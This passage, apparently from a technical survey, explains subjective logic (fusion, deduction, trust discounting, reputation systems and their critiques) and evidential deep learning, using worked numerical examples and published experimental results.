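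Order also matters for one-off events, where Jøsang converts as much belief and disbelief as possible into uncertainty. Van der Heijden and colleagues recommend fusing all the sources before converting. With their three opinions, this leaves the projected probability at 0.721. Converting after fusing the first two would erase most of their evidence, and adding the third would then give 0.802, almost the same as the third source's own 0.8.

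### Multiplication and deduction

Fusion combines several opinions about one proposition. Other operators derive an opinion about a new proposition, and Jøsang modelled them on ordinary probability. If propositions x and y are independent, the probability that both are true is p(x)p(y). Whether or not they are independent, the probability of y is p(x)p(y|x) + p(not x)p(y|not x).

The opinion that x and y are both true has to meet three conditions. Its projected probability P is the product of the two projected probabilities, and its base rate a is the product of the two base rates. Its disbelief is d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂, since "x and y" is false if either part is false. These conditions determine the other two masses:

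u = (1 − d − P)/(1 − a) and b = P − a·u.

Suppose Ann's and Ben's opinions concern two different suppliers, and a builder needs both to deliver on time. Then P is 0.75 × 0.333 = 0.25, a is 0.25 and d is 0.583, so the combined opinion is (0.194, 0.583, 0.222, 0.25).

Multiplication also avoids the problem that Kleene's logic has with long runs of heads. Multiplying n vacuous opinions with base rate 0.5, one for each toss, gives a vacuous opinion with base rate 0.5ⁿ, so the projected probability goes to zero as n grows, as it should.

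Deduction needs an opinion about x and two conditional opinions, one about y if x is true and one about y if x is false. The result is a weighted average of three opinions. The belief in x weights the first conditional opinion, the disbelief weights the second, and the uncertainty weights a third, which applies when nothing is known about x. The projected probability of this third opinion averages those of the two conditional opinions, weighted by the base rate of x. Its uncertainty is as high as possible while its belief is at least the lower of the two conditional beliefs and its disbelief is at least the lower of the two conditional disbeliefs.

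For example, let x be "the factory is running", with the opinion (0.667, 0.167, 0.167, 0.5), and let y be "the delivery will be on time". The opinion about y is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) if the factory is running and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) if it isn't, with base rate 0.5 in both cases. If nothing is known about the factory, the projected probability of y is 0.5 and the opinion is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The deduced belief is then

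0.667 × 0.8 + 0.167 × 0.1 + 0.167 × 0.1 = 0.567.

The same average gives 0.217 for both disbelief and uncertainty. The projected probability is 0.675, which equals the result from ordinary probability, 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15.

The spread is less accurate. An opinion has to correspond to a Beta distribution, but the product of two Beta-distributed chances is generally not Beta-distributed, and neither is the mixture in a deduction. If both distributions are flat, for instance, the product has density −ln p. Subjective logic replaces the true distribution with a Beta that has the correct mean but only an approximate variance. For the two suppliers the approximation is good, with a standard deviation of 0.137 against a true value of 0.141. For the factory it is poor, with a standard deviation of 0.146 against a true value of 0.105 if the three input distributions are independent. The deduced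 opinion is equivalent to about 7 observations, but a Beta with the correct mean and variance would be equivalent to about 17. Such errors can build up in a long chain of deductions.

Second-order Bayesian networks address this by tracking the variance as well as the mean. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which each variable has a probability for every combination of its parents' values. The second-order version puts a distribution over each of those probabilities. The variance of a result is then roughly the sum of the input variances, each multiplied by the square of how strongly the result responds to that input. In the factory example, those responses are 0.7 for the chance that the factory is running, and 0.75 and 0.25 for the two conditional chances. The resulting standard deviation is 0.104, close to the true 0.105. The method fits the Beta only after this step, so that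 it matches both the mean and the variance.

In *Efficient Subjective Bayesian network belief propagation for trees*, Kaplan and Ivanovska (2016) extended second-order inference to tree-shaped networks. When data are incomplete, for example when some records show whether a delivery was late but not whether the factory was running, errors in the estimated probabilities become correlated, so separate variances are no longer enough. Expectation-maximization, the standard algorithm for incomplete data, estimates the probabilities but not the correlations between their errors. In *Second-Order Learning and Inference using Incomplete Data for Uncertain Bayesian Networks*, Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues developed two ways to calculate these correlations for a network with two variables.

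### The 2014 critique

Dezert and colleagues examined the foundations of subjective logic in 2014 and concluded that they could not "reasonably recommend" it for fusion. Their most serious objection was to the consensus rule, now called cumulative fusion. In Dempster's rule, the product b₁b₂ adds to the fused belief because both sources support the proposition. In the cumulative rule, this product is missing from the numerator, and the denominator K equals 1 − C − b₁b₂ − d₁d₂, where C is the conflict. The rule therefore removes agreement in the same way as conflict, which they called "totally illogical".

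The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow if masses represent counts. In that case b₁u₂ is Ann's count, rescaled so that it can be added to Ben's, rather than the probability that one source believes while the other is unsure. Agreement enters through the sum of b₁/u₁ and b₂/u₂, so its effect differs from that of conflict. If Ben had the same record as Ann, eight punctual deliveries and two late ones, but from separate orders, belief would rise from 0.667 to 0.727 and uncertainty would fall to 0.091. If Ben had the opposite record, belief and disbelief would both be 0.455.

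Adding b₁b₂ back would create observations that nobody made. Dempster's result for Ann and Ben is equivalent to 21 deliveries, although they had only 14 between them. The extra seven come from the products r₁r₂/W and s₁s₂/W. If the prior weight W were 1, there would be 14 extra deliveries, so Dempster's result depends on W, unlike the pooled records.

The objection has more force when the proposition is a single fact. Suppose each of two independent tests alone would raise the probability that a suspect was at the scene from 0.5 to 0.75. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 3 to 1 by 3 to 1, which gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. If each test's result is the opinion (0.667, 0.167, 0.167, 0.5), Dempster's rule gives 0.875 and cumulative fusion only 0.773. Even with a hundred such tests, cumulative fusion would give just below 0.8, because it estimates how often something happens, and eight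 in ten of the observations each opinion represents are favourable. Yet Jøsang recommends cumulative fusion for fingerprint, voice and face sensors that authenticate a person, and for witnesses who say whether they saw the accused, where agreement should count for more than the rule allows.

Another part of the complaint is also valid. The fused uncertainty mass depends only on u₁ and u₂, so it is the same whether the sources agree or contradict each other. Suppose one customer reports 80 of 100 deliveries on time and another reports 20 of 100. Cumulative fusion gives a chance of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.035, although the obvious explanation is that the two customers received different service. With Ann's original record and its reverse, consensus and compromise fusion would raise uncertainty from 0.167 to 0.411, but that rule cannot be interpreted as adding or averaging counts.

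Dezert and colleagues also noted that the consensus rule gives 0/0 when both opinions are dogmatic. They did not consider this very serious, because giving both opinions the same small uncertainty and letting it shrink to zero yields their average. But the limit depends on how the uncertainties shrink. If Ann's is always a third of Ben's, Ann's opinion receives three-quarters of the weight. Two dogmatic opinions don't determine the weights, so someone has to supply them. Jøsang's 2018 article and van der Heijden and colleagues' paper both print a general formula that makes these weights proportional to u. The weights should be proportional to 1/u, since the source with less uncertainty has more evidence. The error doesn't affect Jøsang's default of equal weights.

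The third criticism was of the "normal" model of 2003, which reduces beliefs about several answers to an opinion about one. For the dog in the blurred photograph, the 2001 version kept the masses (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and set the base rate to 0.4. The normal model sets the base rate to 1/3 and changes the masses to (0.15, 0.4, 0.45), which gives the same projected probability of 0.3. Dezert and colleagues found in the literature no solid argument for changing the masses, but there is one, which is that of all the opinions with the required base rate and projected probability, the normal model's opinion has the most uncertainty possible without reducing the original belief or disbelief.

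Their replacement multiplies the uncertainty by the ratio of the yes-or-no question's entropy to that of the full set of answers. They argued that fewer possible answers should mean less uncertainty. But if nothing is known about which of the three animals is in the photograph, their formula gives "it is a dog" a belief of 0.14, a disbelief of 0.28 and an uncertainty of only 0.58. Under the Beta mapping with W = 2, that is equivalent to about one and a half observations, although there has been none. The normal model leaves the opinion vacuous. This dispute affects only opinions derived from a larger set of answers, and Ann and Ben can form theirs directly from counts.

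Dezert and colleagues made a stronger argument about the Beta mapping, for which they listed three published versions. With base rate a, the first Beta parameter was 1 + b/u in 1997, 2a + 2b/u in 2003 and 2004, and, by their account, 1 + W·b/u in the 2013 draft. The 1997 version turns Ann's opinion into Beta(5, 2), which has a mean of 0.714 instead of 0.75. The second version gives Beta(9, 3), which has the right mean. Contrary to the critique, the third agrees with the second when W is 2 and a is 0.5, but it gives the wrong mean for other base rates. Only aW + W·b/u matches the projected probability of every opinion, so the 1997 mapping is incompatible with the later theory.

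They also objected that the 2003 mapping is not one-to-one, since an opinion has three free numbers and a Beta distribution has only two. The objection holds unless the base rate is given separately. For example, Beta(9, 3) corresponds to Ann's opinion if the base rate is 0.5, but to (0.733, 0.1, 0.167) if the base rate is 0.1.

Jøsang's 2018 article does not mention the critique, although it derives cumulative fusion from added counts, which answers the charge about agreement. Van der Heijden and colleagues did reply, saying that the competing mappings were the main issue and that Jøsang's 2016 book had settled it by giving one clear mapping. They also considered the other concerns sufficiently resolved, citing the continued publication of work on subjective logic. Those publications show that researchers still found the calculus useful, but they don't address the agreement of independent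 tests about a single fact.

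## Reputation systems and trust between agents, 2002 to 2016

Ann and Ben formed their opinions of the supplier from their own orders. Someone who has never ordered has to rely on reports from other people, who may be careless or dishonest. Online auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to deal with this through reputation systems, which collect ratings after each sale and publish a score for every trader. Many early scores were improvised, for example by adding up the ratings. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed deriving the score from a Beta distribution instead.

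### Ratings as counts

A trader with r good ratings and s bad ones gets the distribution Beta(r + 1, s + 1), and the score is its mean, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). This is the projected probability of an opinion with a prior weight of 2 and a base rate of 0.5. Seven good ratings and one bad one give Beta(8, 2) and a score of 0.8, while a newcomer starts at 0.5. Ratings can be fractional, so a buyer who is half satisfied can add 0.5 to each count. The system can also give expensive sales more weight, which makes it harder to build a reputation on cheap ones.

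Traders' behavior can change, so Jøsang and Ismail added a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the old counts of good and bad ratings by this factor before it adds each new rating. With a factor of 0.9, the trader with seven good ratings and one bad one scores 0.74 if the bad rating came last and 0.81 if it came first. The effect is larger when a trader with a long good record starts getting bad ratings. After 25 good ratings followed by five bad ones, the score is 0.81 without forgetting and 0.56 with it.

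Forgetting also limits how much evidence the system can accumulate. With a forgetting factor of f, the sum of the two counts never exceeds 1/(1 − f), which is 10 for a factor of 0.9. A trader with thousands of perfect sales would therefore score at most 11/12, and the uncertainty mass would never fall below 1/6.

### Unfair ratings

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Researchers call false praise "ballot stuffing" and false complaints "bad-mouthing". One person can do either under many invented identities, and a trader with a ruined reputation can return under a new name. Jøsang and Ismail assumed that some other mechanism would solve this identity problem by authenticating the traders.

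In 2004 Andrew Whitby, Jøsang and Jadwiga Indulska proposed a filter for unfair ratings. It forms a Beta distribution from each rater's ratings and checks whether the trader's overall score is plausible under that distribution. If the score falls in an extreme tail, say the lowest or highest 1%, the filter drops that rater, recalculates the score and repeats the check.

Suppose ten customers rate a seller ten times each. Seven honest customers each report eight good sales and two bad ones, and three liars each report ten bad ones. The overall score is 0.56. A liar's distribution, Beta(1, 11), has 99% of its probability below 0.34, so the filter drops all three liars and the score rises to 0.79. With seven liars and three honest customers, the overall score starts at 0.25. That score is plausible under the liars' distributions but not under the honest customers', so the filter drops the honest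 customers and the score falls to 0.01. The method needs a clear majority of fair ratings, so an attacker with enough false identities can defeat it.

TRAVOS, a trust model by Luke Teacy and colleagues, compares an adviser's past reports with how the sellers later behaved, and gives less weight to advisers whose reports proved inaccurate. This can work without an honest majority, but it requires experience with each adviser, and it performs poorly when sellers' behaviour varies widely.

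### Trust discounting

Subjective logic has its own operation for weighing a report by trust in its source. Suppose Cara has never used the supplier and asks Ann, whose opinion is (0.667, 0.167, 0.167). If Cara gives Ann's reports a trust weight of t, discounting multiplies Ann's belief and disbelief by t and assigns the rest to uncertainty:

b = t·b₁, d = t·d₁, u = 1 − t(b₁ + d₁).

With t = 0.75, Cara's opinion is (0.5, 0.125, 0.375). Its projected probability is 0.688, lower than Ann's 0.75 because discounting moves it towards the base rate of 0.5.

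Cara's trust in Ann is itself an opinion, and Jøsang has converted it into t in two ways. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) used only its belief mass, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still gives that formula. Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015), in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, used the projected probability, which includes a share of the uncertainty. The choice matters most for complete strangers, whose reports have no weight under the 2002 formula but a weight equal to the base rate under the 2015 one. Jøsang and colleagues give the example of a tourist who assumes that locals usually know good restaurants, and so accepts a stranger's tip. But under the 2015 formula, a known liar who changes names gets the same weight as any other stranger.

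Discounting keeps the uncertainty mass u from falling below 1 − t, so a discounted opinion never represents more than W·t/(1 − t) observations, where W is the prior weight. With W = 2 and t = 0.75, the limit is 2 × 0.75/0.25 = 6. Ann's ten deliveries count for 3.3 observations, while a hundred with the same proportion on time would count for 5.6, and a thousand for 5.95.

Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, consider this behaviour counter-intuitive. Suppose Cara has had six good experiences of Ann's advice and no bad ones, which gives a belief mass of 0.75. However many deliveries Ann has seen, the report then counts for at most six, which is the number of Cara's experiences with Ann. (Škorić and colleagues print a quarter of that number as the limit, but their own conversion between opinions and evidence gives the full number.)

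Whether the ceiling is a fault depends on what the trust weight means. If a weight of 0.75 means there is a 25% chance that Ann's whole report is worthless, adding more deliveries to it doesn't reduce that chance. Suppose Ann reports an unlimited record with 80% of deliveries on time. Cara should then put three-quarters of the probability on an on-time chance of exactly 0.8 and spread the rest evenly from 0 to 1. The result has the same mean as the discounted opinion's Beta, 0.725, but a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.15, so the discounted opinion would make Cara a little too certain even with the ceiling. If 0.75 instead means that a random quarter of Ann's records are unusable, the rest are sound, and a longer record should count for more without limit.

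### Trust networks

Reports often pass through several people. Subjective logic models these paths as a network whose links are opinions. It distinguishes referral trust, which concerns someone's recommendations, from functional trust, which concerns the thing being judged. A valid chain is made of referral links and ends with one functional link. For example, Cara might trust Dan's recommendations, Dan might trust Ann's, and Ann might have an opinion about the supplier.

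Cumulative fusion counts the same evidence twice when one witness's opinion arrives by two paths. Suppose Cara gives both Dan and Eve a trust weight of 0.9, and both trust Ann completely and pass on Ann's opinion. Each path gives Cara the opinion (0.6, 0.15, 0.25), equivalent to six observations. Cumulative fusion adds these to make twelve, so Cara ends up more certain than Ann, who saw only ten deliveries.

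Jøsang's remedy is to write the calculation in a canonical form that uses every link only once. Here Cara would first fuse Dan's and Eve's recommendations of Ann, and then discount Ann's opinion once. But Škorić and colleagues point out that no such form exists if Dan also vouches for Eve. An analyst then has to delete a link, usually the least certain one, and loses the information in it. Another technique splits a link into several copies, but it doesn't work if the network contains a loop, such as when Dan and Eve vouch for each other.

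The order of operations causes problems even with a single witness, because discounting does not distribute over fusion. Suppose Ann has seen 20 deliveries in two batches of ten, with eight on time in each. If Cara discounts the combined report with t = 0.75, it counts for 4.3 observations. If she discounts each batch separately and then fuses them, they count for 6.7, which is above the supposed ceiling of six. Twenty reports of one delivery each, treated the same way, would count for 13.3. A witness can therefore gain influence by splitting a report into smaller ones.

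Škorić and colleagues give a similar example, in which Bob tests the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and again on Tuesday. Alice's uncertainty mass is 0.449 if she fuses Bob's results before discounting them and 0.345 if she discounts them first. They trace the discrepancy to fusion adding evidence while discounting multiplies belief masses. A discounted opinion mixes evidence about Bob with evidence from him, so discounting his two reports separately counts Alice's trust in him twice.

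### Evidence-based subjective logic

Škorić and colleagues wanted to combine subjective logic with flow-based reputation systems such as EigenTrust and PageRank. These systems start with initial scores and repeatedly update each one using others' ratings, weighted by the raters' own scores, until the scores settle. They can handle any network, including networks with loops, but the scores don't show how much evidence they are based on.

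The proposed solution, evidence-based subjective logic, keeps cumulative fusion but changes discounting. It multiplies the observation counts by a weight g between 0 and 1, which depends on trust in the source:

(r, s) becomes (g·r, g·s).

With g = 0.75, Ann's eight on-time deliveries and two late ones become 6 and 1.5, and Cara's opinion is (0.632, 0.158, 0.211). A thousand deliveries would count for 750. Scaling two sets of counts and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then scaling, so it no longer matters how Ann divides up the report.

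The new rule also lets a calculation use the same referral link many times, because trust in a messenger only sets a weight and adds no evidence about the supplier. In the example with Dan and Eve, Cara pools their evidence about Ann, calculates one weight from it, and applies that weight to Ann's deliveries, so the result can't exceed ten observations. This relies on Škorić and colleagues' assumption that everyone publishes their opinions, which lets Cara know which evidence is Ann's. If Dan and Eve passed on numbers without naming their source, Cara would still count Ann's deliveries twice.

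They tested the rule on a network of seven users in which only the last had direct evidence, 10 good observations and 90 bad ones. In canonical form, ordinary subjective logic reduced these 100 observations to about 0.3 by the time they reached the first user, while the new rule, with g equal to the belief mass, kept about 42. When the number of bad observations rose to 900, the bad evidence reaching the first user rose tenfold under the new rule but by only about an eighth under the old one.

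These results also show a weakness, which is that doubts about the start of a chain can disappear further along. The first user had a poor record with their only direct contact, 400 good experiences and 300 bad, but this hardly affected the final weight. That weight was 0.417, almost exactly the belief mass of the last referral link alone. This happened because links in the middle of the network had 500 good experiences each, and several hundred good experiences give a weight close to 1 even after heavy scaling.

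The new rule also removes the old ceiling, which had offered some protection against lies. Suppose Cara gives a seller's friend a trust weight of only 0.1, and the friend invents 1,000 perfect deliveries. The report counts for at most 0.22 observations under ordinary discounting, but for 100 under the new rule. Škorić and colleagues warn that indirect opinions close to full belief can overwhelm direct experience, and they left tests of slander, self-promotion and false identities to future work.

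The algebra doesn't determine g either. Candidates include the belief mass, its square root, and the projected probability, which would give some weight even to strangers. A proof shows that no choice of g can both give full weight to a fully trusted source and produce the same result whether trust opinions are fused before or after discounting. A variant that makes g proportional to the amount of good evidence about the source satisfies all the usual laws of algebra, but it ignores bad evidence about the source, and it let almost no evidence through in the seven-user test.

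Škorić and colleagues tested their new rule on real records from Tribler, a file-sharing program, covering 44,796 interactions between 10,364 nodes grouped into 200 clusters. They counted uploads as good evidence and downloads as bad. The repeated calculation settled after 47 rounds with the belief mass as the weight and after 24 with its square root, while the corresponding calculation with ordinary discounting had not settled after 1,000. The new rule also spread more evidence through the network, which they count in its favour. Nobody knew how trustworthy the users were, so the test shows that the method is practical but not that its scores are accurate.

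### A simulation with known answers

Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2015), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, compared discounting rules in a simulation where the true trustworthiness of every agent was known. They began with three requirements. If a source is certain that a statement is true, the listener's opinion of the statement should equal the listener's trust in the source. If the source knows nothing, the listener should learn nothing. And the listener's belief in the statement should never exceed their belief that the source is trustworthy. Jøsang's discounting meets the last two requirements but not the first, because it turns distrust of the source into uncertainty, not the disbelief that the first requires. Treating distrust as disbelief makes sense for a source that tends to say the opposite of the truth, but less sense for one that is uninformed.

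Cerutti and colleagues proposed three "graphical" rules that treat the source's opinion as a point in the opinion triangle and map it into the region that the listener's trust allows. They also tested a simpler rule, with b = b₁·b_T, d = b₁·d_T + d₁ and u = b₁·u_T + u₁, where 1 marks the source's opinion and T the trust opinion. They acknowledge a flaw in this rule, which is that the listener completely believes a source that is certain something is false, however little the listener trusts it. They combined each of the four rules with a new fusion rule that averages the opinions, weighting each by the projected probability of trust in its source.

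Each simulated network had 50 agents, and each agent had a randomly chosen probability of telling the truth. The chance of a link from one agent to another ranged from 5% to 25%. Agents first questioned their neighbours between 2 and 29 times, using a question with a known answer, and formed opinions from the counts of true and false replies. An explorer then asked its neighbours about agents it didn't know, added those agents to its contacts, and repeated this until it found no new agents. Agents that lied about others gave random opinions.

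The researchers measured how far each of the explorer's final opinions was from the truth in two ways. One was the error in the projected probability. The other was the straight-line distance to the ideal opinion (p, 1 − p, 0), where p is the agent's true probability of honesty. The medians were as follows, with Jøsang's operators run alongside each alternative:

| Discounting rule | Error in probability | Jøsang's operators | Distance to ideal opinion | Jøsang's operators |
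|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical 1 | 0.141 | 0.144 | 0.415 | 0.585 |
| Simple | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.454 | 0.608 |
| Graphical 2 | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.457 | 0.584 |
| Graphical 3 | 0.163 | 0.145 | 0.607 | 0.593 |

Cerutti and colleagues conclude that the first graphical rule outperforms Jøsang's operators by 5% on one measure and 56% on the other. These percentages come from a test that ranks the paired differences and compares the rank totals, so they are not reductions in error. The median error in probability fell by only 0.003, which is statistically significant in such a large simulation but has little practical value.

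The gain in distance is much larger, but distance is measured from an ideal opinion with no uncertainty mass. This penalises all uncertainty, even when the explorer has heard only a few unreliable reports and ought to be uncertain. Jøsang's discounting adds uncertainty by design, so it is bound to score badly. A fairer test would check whether the true probabilities fall within the spread of the corresponding Beta distributions as often as they should. The study also changed discounting and fusion together, so it can't show which change made the difference.

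### Revising trust when sources conflict

All the rules so far take trust in each source as given. But if two people contradict each other about the same event, at least one must be wrong, so the listener has a reason to trust them less. Jøsang and colleagues measure the conflict between two discounted opinions as the difference between their projected probabilities, multiplied by (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂), so two very uncertain opinions conflict little even if their probabilities are far apart. The method then divides the loss of trust between the sources in proportion to their uncertainty masses, so the less certain source loses more.

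Suppose Cara gives a trust weight of 0.75 to both Ann and Ben, who claim to describe the same deliveries. Ann's discounted opinion has a projected probability of 0.688 and an uncertainty mass of 0.375. Ben's has a projected probability of 0.375 and an uncertainty mass of 0.5. The conflict between them is 0.313 × 0.625 × 0.5, or 0.098. Ann takes 43% of the blame and Ben 57%, which lowers Cara's trust to 0.72 in Ann and 0.71 in Ben. Cara then discounts and fuses their opinions again with the new weights.

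Jøsang and colleagues simulated pairs of advisers to see whether the rule revises the right opinions. Across random pairs, the correlation between an adviser's error and the amount of revision was 0.33. It reached 0.77 for an adviser who was right 10% of the time, paired with one who was right 90%. For the good adviser in such a pair, the correlation was −0.05, so the revisions did not help there. The rule is also easy to exploit because it treats certainty as a sign of reliability. A liar who invents 1,000 late deliveries has less uncertainty than Ann with ten real ones, and the rule would assign Ann 60% of the blame. Jøsang and colleagues note that honest sources can also disagree if their samples are small or they observed the supplier at different times.

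### Uses since 2025

Recent systems apply these methods to groups of agents built on large language models. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiate repeatedly and keep a Beta reputation for each counterpart. The language model only counts good and bad events in the public transcript, and ordinary code calculates the scores. Old evidence loses weight over time, which keeps every score between 1/12 and 11/12. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a shared knowledge base in which an agent's voting weight combines a Beta reputation that decays over time with a score from EigenTrust. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) keeps separate Beta ratings for how well an agent behaves and how reliably it reports on others, much like the distinction between functional and referral trust.

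Other researchers have applied trust discounting to machine learning. *PaTAS* (2025) uses it, together with fusion and deduction, to assess how far a neural network can be trusted. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) applies it to training data labelled by several people. The method turns each person's label into an opinion, discounts it according to that person's reliability, and combines the results by cumulative fusion. This gives each example a Dirichlet distribution over its possible labels, which narrows as more people label the example.

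## Evidential deep learning for classification, 2018

In the uses of subjective logic described so far, the counts behind an opinion came from experience, such as deliveries, ratings or answers to test questions. A classifier has no such record for a new photograph, because nobody has labelled it yet. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) proposed training a neural network to produce the counts. The network takes an image and outputs one number per class, which they treat as the amount of evidence for that class.

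### From scores to an opinion

An ordinary classifier passes its K scores, z₁ to z_K, through softmax. The 2018 method replaces softmax with an activation that never gives a negative value. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, while most later work prefers smoother functions that are easier to train. The remaining steps are the mapping between opinions and Dirichlet distributions:

- evidence: eₖ = max(0, zₖ)
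- Dirichlet parameters: αₖ = eₖ + 1
- total strength: S = α₁ + … + α_K
- belief: bₖ = eₖ/S
- uncertainty mass, or vacuity: u = K/S
- projected probability: Pₖ = αₖ/S

*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces the 1 in the second line to a base rate of 1/K and a prior weight of K.

Unlike softmax probabilities, this output depends on the overall level of the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a vacuity of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Softmax would give the same probabilities for scores of 12, 11 and 10 as for the first set, but here they give a vacuity of 0.08 and probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, as if there were plenty of evidence, almost evenly divided.

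Suppose a network with three classes outputs evidence (8, 1, 0) for an image of the first class. Then α = (9, 2, 1) and S = 12. The beliefs are 0.667, 0.083 and 0, the vacuity is 3/12 = 0.25, and the projected probabilities are 0.75, 0.167 and 0.083.

### The squared-error loss

The training data contain labels but no correct values for the evidence, so the loss has to work from labels alone. Let yₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network had output a single probability vector π, its squared error would be the sum of (yₖ − πₖ)². The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over such vectors instead, so Sensoy and colleagues average the squared error over that distribution. For one class, the average is

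E[(yₖ − πₖ)²] = yₖ² − 2yₖE[πₖ] + E[πₖ²].

The mean of πₖ is Pₖ, and the mean of its square is Pₖ² plus its variance. Substituting these and adding up the classes gives

L = Σ (yₖ − Pₖ)² + Σ Pₖ(1 − Pₖ)/(S + 1).

The first sum is the error of the projected probabilities and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. In the example, the error is 0.0625 + 0.0278 + 0.0069 = 0.097 and the variance is 0.031, so the loss is 0.128. One more unit of evidence for the correct class would lower the loss to 0.110. Removing the single unit for the second class instead would lower it to 0.076.

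Sensoy and colleagues proved three properties of this loss. For each class, the variance term is smaller than the error term, which they take to mean that fitting the labels has priority. The error falls when evidence for the correct class rises, and also when the network removes evidence from the wrong class with the most. This last result does not extend to every wrong class. If the first class is correct but the evidence is (0, 9, 0), adding a unit for the third class lowers the error from 1.54 to 1.47, because it reduces the probability assigned to the second class.

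The paper also gives two losses based on cross-entropy. The first averages the probability of the correct class c over the Dirichlet and then takes the negative logarithm, which gives log S − log α_c, or 0.288 in the example. This is the ordinary cross-entropy of the projected probability. The second averages the cross-entropy over the Dirichlet, which gives ψ(S) − ψ(α_c), or 0.302, where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Sensoy and colleagues preferred squared error because in their trials these two losses produced excessively high beliefs and were less stable. They left the theoretical explanation to future work.

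### The penalty on misleading evidence

The squared-error loss can leave a lot of evidence on wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to treat a large loop as evidence for the digit zero. If only a few sixes have the same loop, weakening the response to loops would raise the loss on the zeros by more than it would lower it on the sixes, so the network keeps producing some evidence for zero when given those sixes. Increasing the evidence for all classes in proportion even lowers the loss. Multiplying evidence of (8, 1, 0) by ten, to (80, 10, 0), cuts the loss from 0.128 to 0.033.

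They therefore added a penalty, whose purpose is to bring the total evidence down to zero for images that the network cannot classify correctly. It first sets the correct class's parameter to 1, so that evidence for that class costs nothing. In the example this turns (9, 2, 1) into (1, 2, 1). The penalty is the KL divergence from the resulting Dirichlet to the flat one. If α̃ₖ are the altered parameters and S̃ is their sum, the formula is

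KL = log[Γ(S̃) / (Γ(K) × Γ(α̃₁) × … × Γ(α̃_K))] + Σ (α̃ₖ − 1)(ψ(α̃ₖ) − ψ(S̃)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which equals (n − 1)! for a whole number n. Here the first term is log 3 and the second is −5/6, so the penalty is 1.099 − 0.833 = 0.265. For evidence of (80, 10, 0) it would be 2.45, which far outweighs the gain in squared error.

The weight on the penalty rises during training. In epoch t (the t-th pass through the training data), it is t/10, up to a maximum of 1, so the total loss in the example is 0.261 in epoch 5 and 0.393 from epoch 10 onwards. A full penalty from the start could push the network to a flat output on images it would otherwise have learned to classify.

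The penalty does more than its stated purpose requires. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, note that it applies to every training image, including those the network classifies correctly. They argue that a badly written 3 ought to produce some evidence for 8. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they trained the 2018 method with and without the penalty:

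| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean evidence for the correct class | 283 | 1,123 |
| Mean evidence for the wrong classes | 1.7 | 49 |
| Mean evidence on OOD images | 29 | 471 |
| Accuracy (%) | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| OOD detection score | 82.3 | 84.5 |

The penalty widened the relative gap between familiar and unfamiliar images from a factor of about 2.5 to about 10, yet the detection score fell. Averages can hide a great deal of overlap between individual images. Even with the penalty, 29 units of evidence over ten classes correspond to a vacuity of only 0.26, far below the value of 1 that represents a complete lack of evidence.

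The penalty also makes truly ambiguous inputs, whose uncertainty is aleatoric, look as if they lack evidence. Suppose identical images carry one of two labels half the time and the other label the rest. Without the penalty, the average loss keeps falling as the network adds equal evidence for both classes, so vacuity tends to zero. With the penalty at full weight, evidence for either class is misleading half the time, and the average loss is lowest with about 0.12 units of evidence per class. The vacuity is then 0.89, however many such images the training set contains. By comparison, the coin with 500 heads and 500 tails had a vacuity of 0.002 under subjective logic.

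*Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (Davies, Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this in trained networks. Davies and colleagues trained 90 networks on handwritten digits and found a correlation of −0.9975 between the uncertainty for each digit and the share of its images that the network recognised. On film reviews, a simple classifier that saw only the total strength could tell positive reviews from negative ones 94% of the time, as often as the full model. A measure of the amount of evidence should not reveal which answer the evidence favours. They blame the penalty, but they compared the method with others that train on unfamiliar inputs, not with the same networks trained without the penalty.

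### The original experiments

Sensoy and colleagues tested the method with LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. They followed an experimental design by Louizos and Welling, and compared the evidential network with an ordinary softmax network trained with weight decay, a network that used dropout sampling, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian neural networks.

On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the evidential network was 99.3% accurate, and the other methods ranged from 99.1% to 99.5%. A harder test used a larger LeNet and five of the CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). The evidential network reached 83%, against 76% for the softmax network, 79% for the ensemble and 84% for dropout sampling. The new output layer reduced accuracy little or not at all, even though completely vacuous predictions counted as errors. When the network abstained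 on images whose vacuity exceeded a chosen threshold, its accuracy on the remaining images rose towards 100% as the threshold fell.

In one demonstration, the researchers gradually rotated a handwritten 1. The softmax network classified it as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high probability in both cases. The evidential network's vacuity rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

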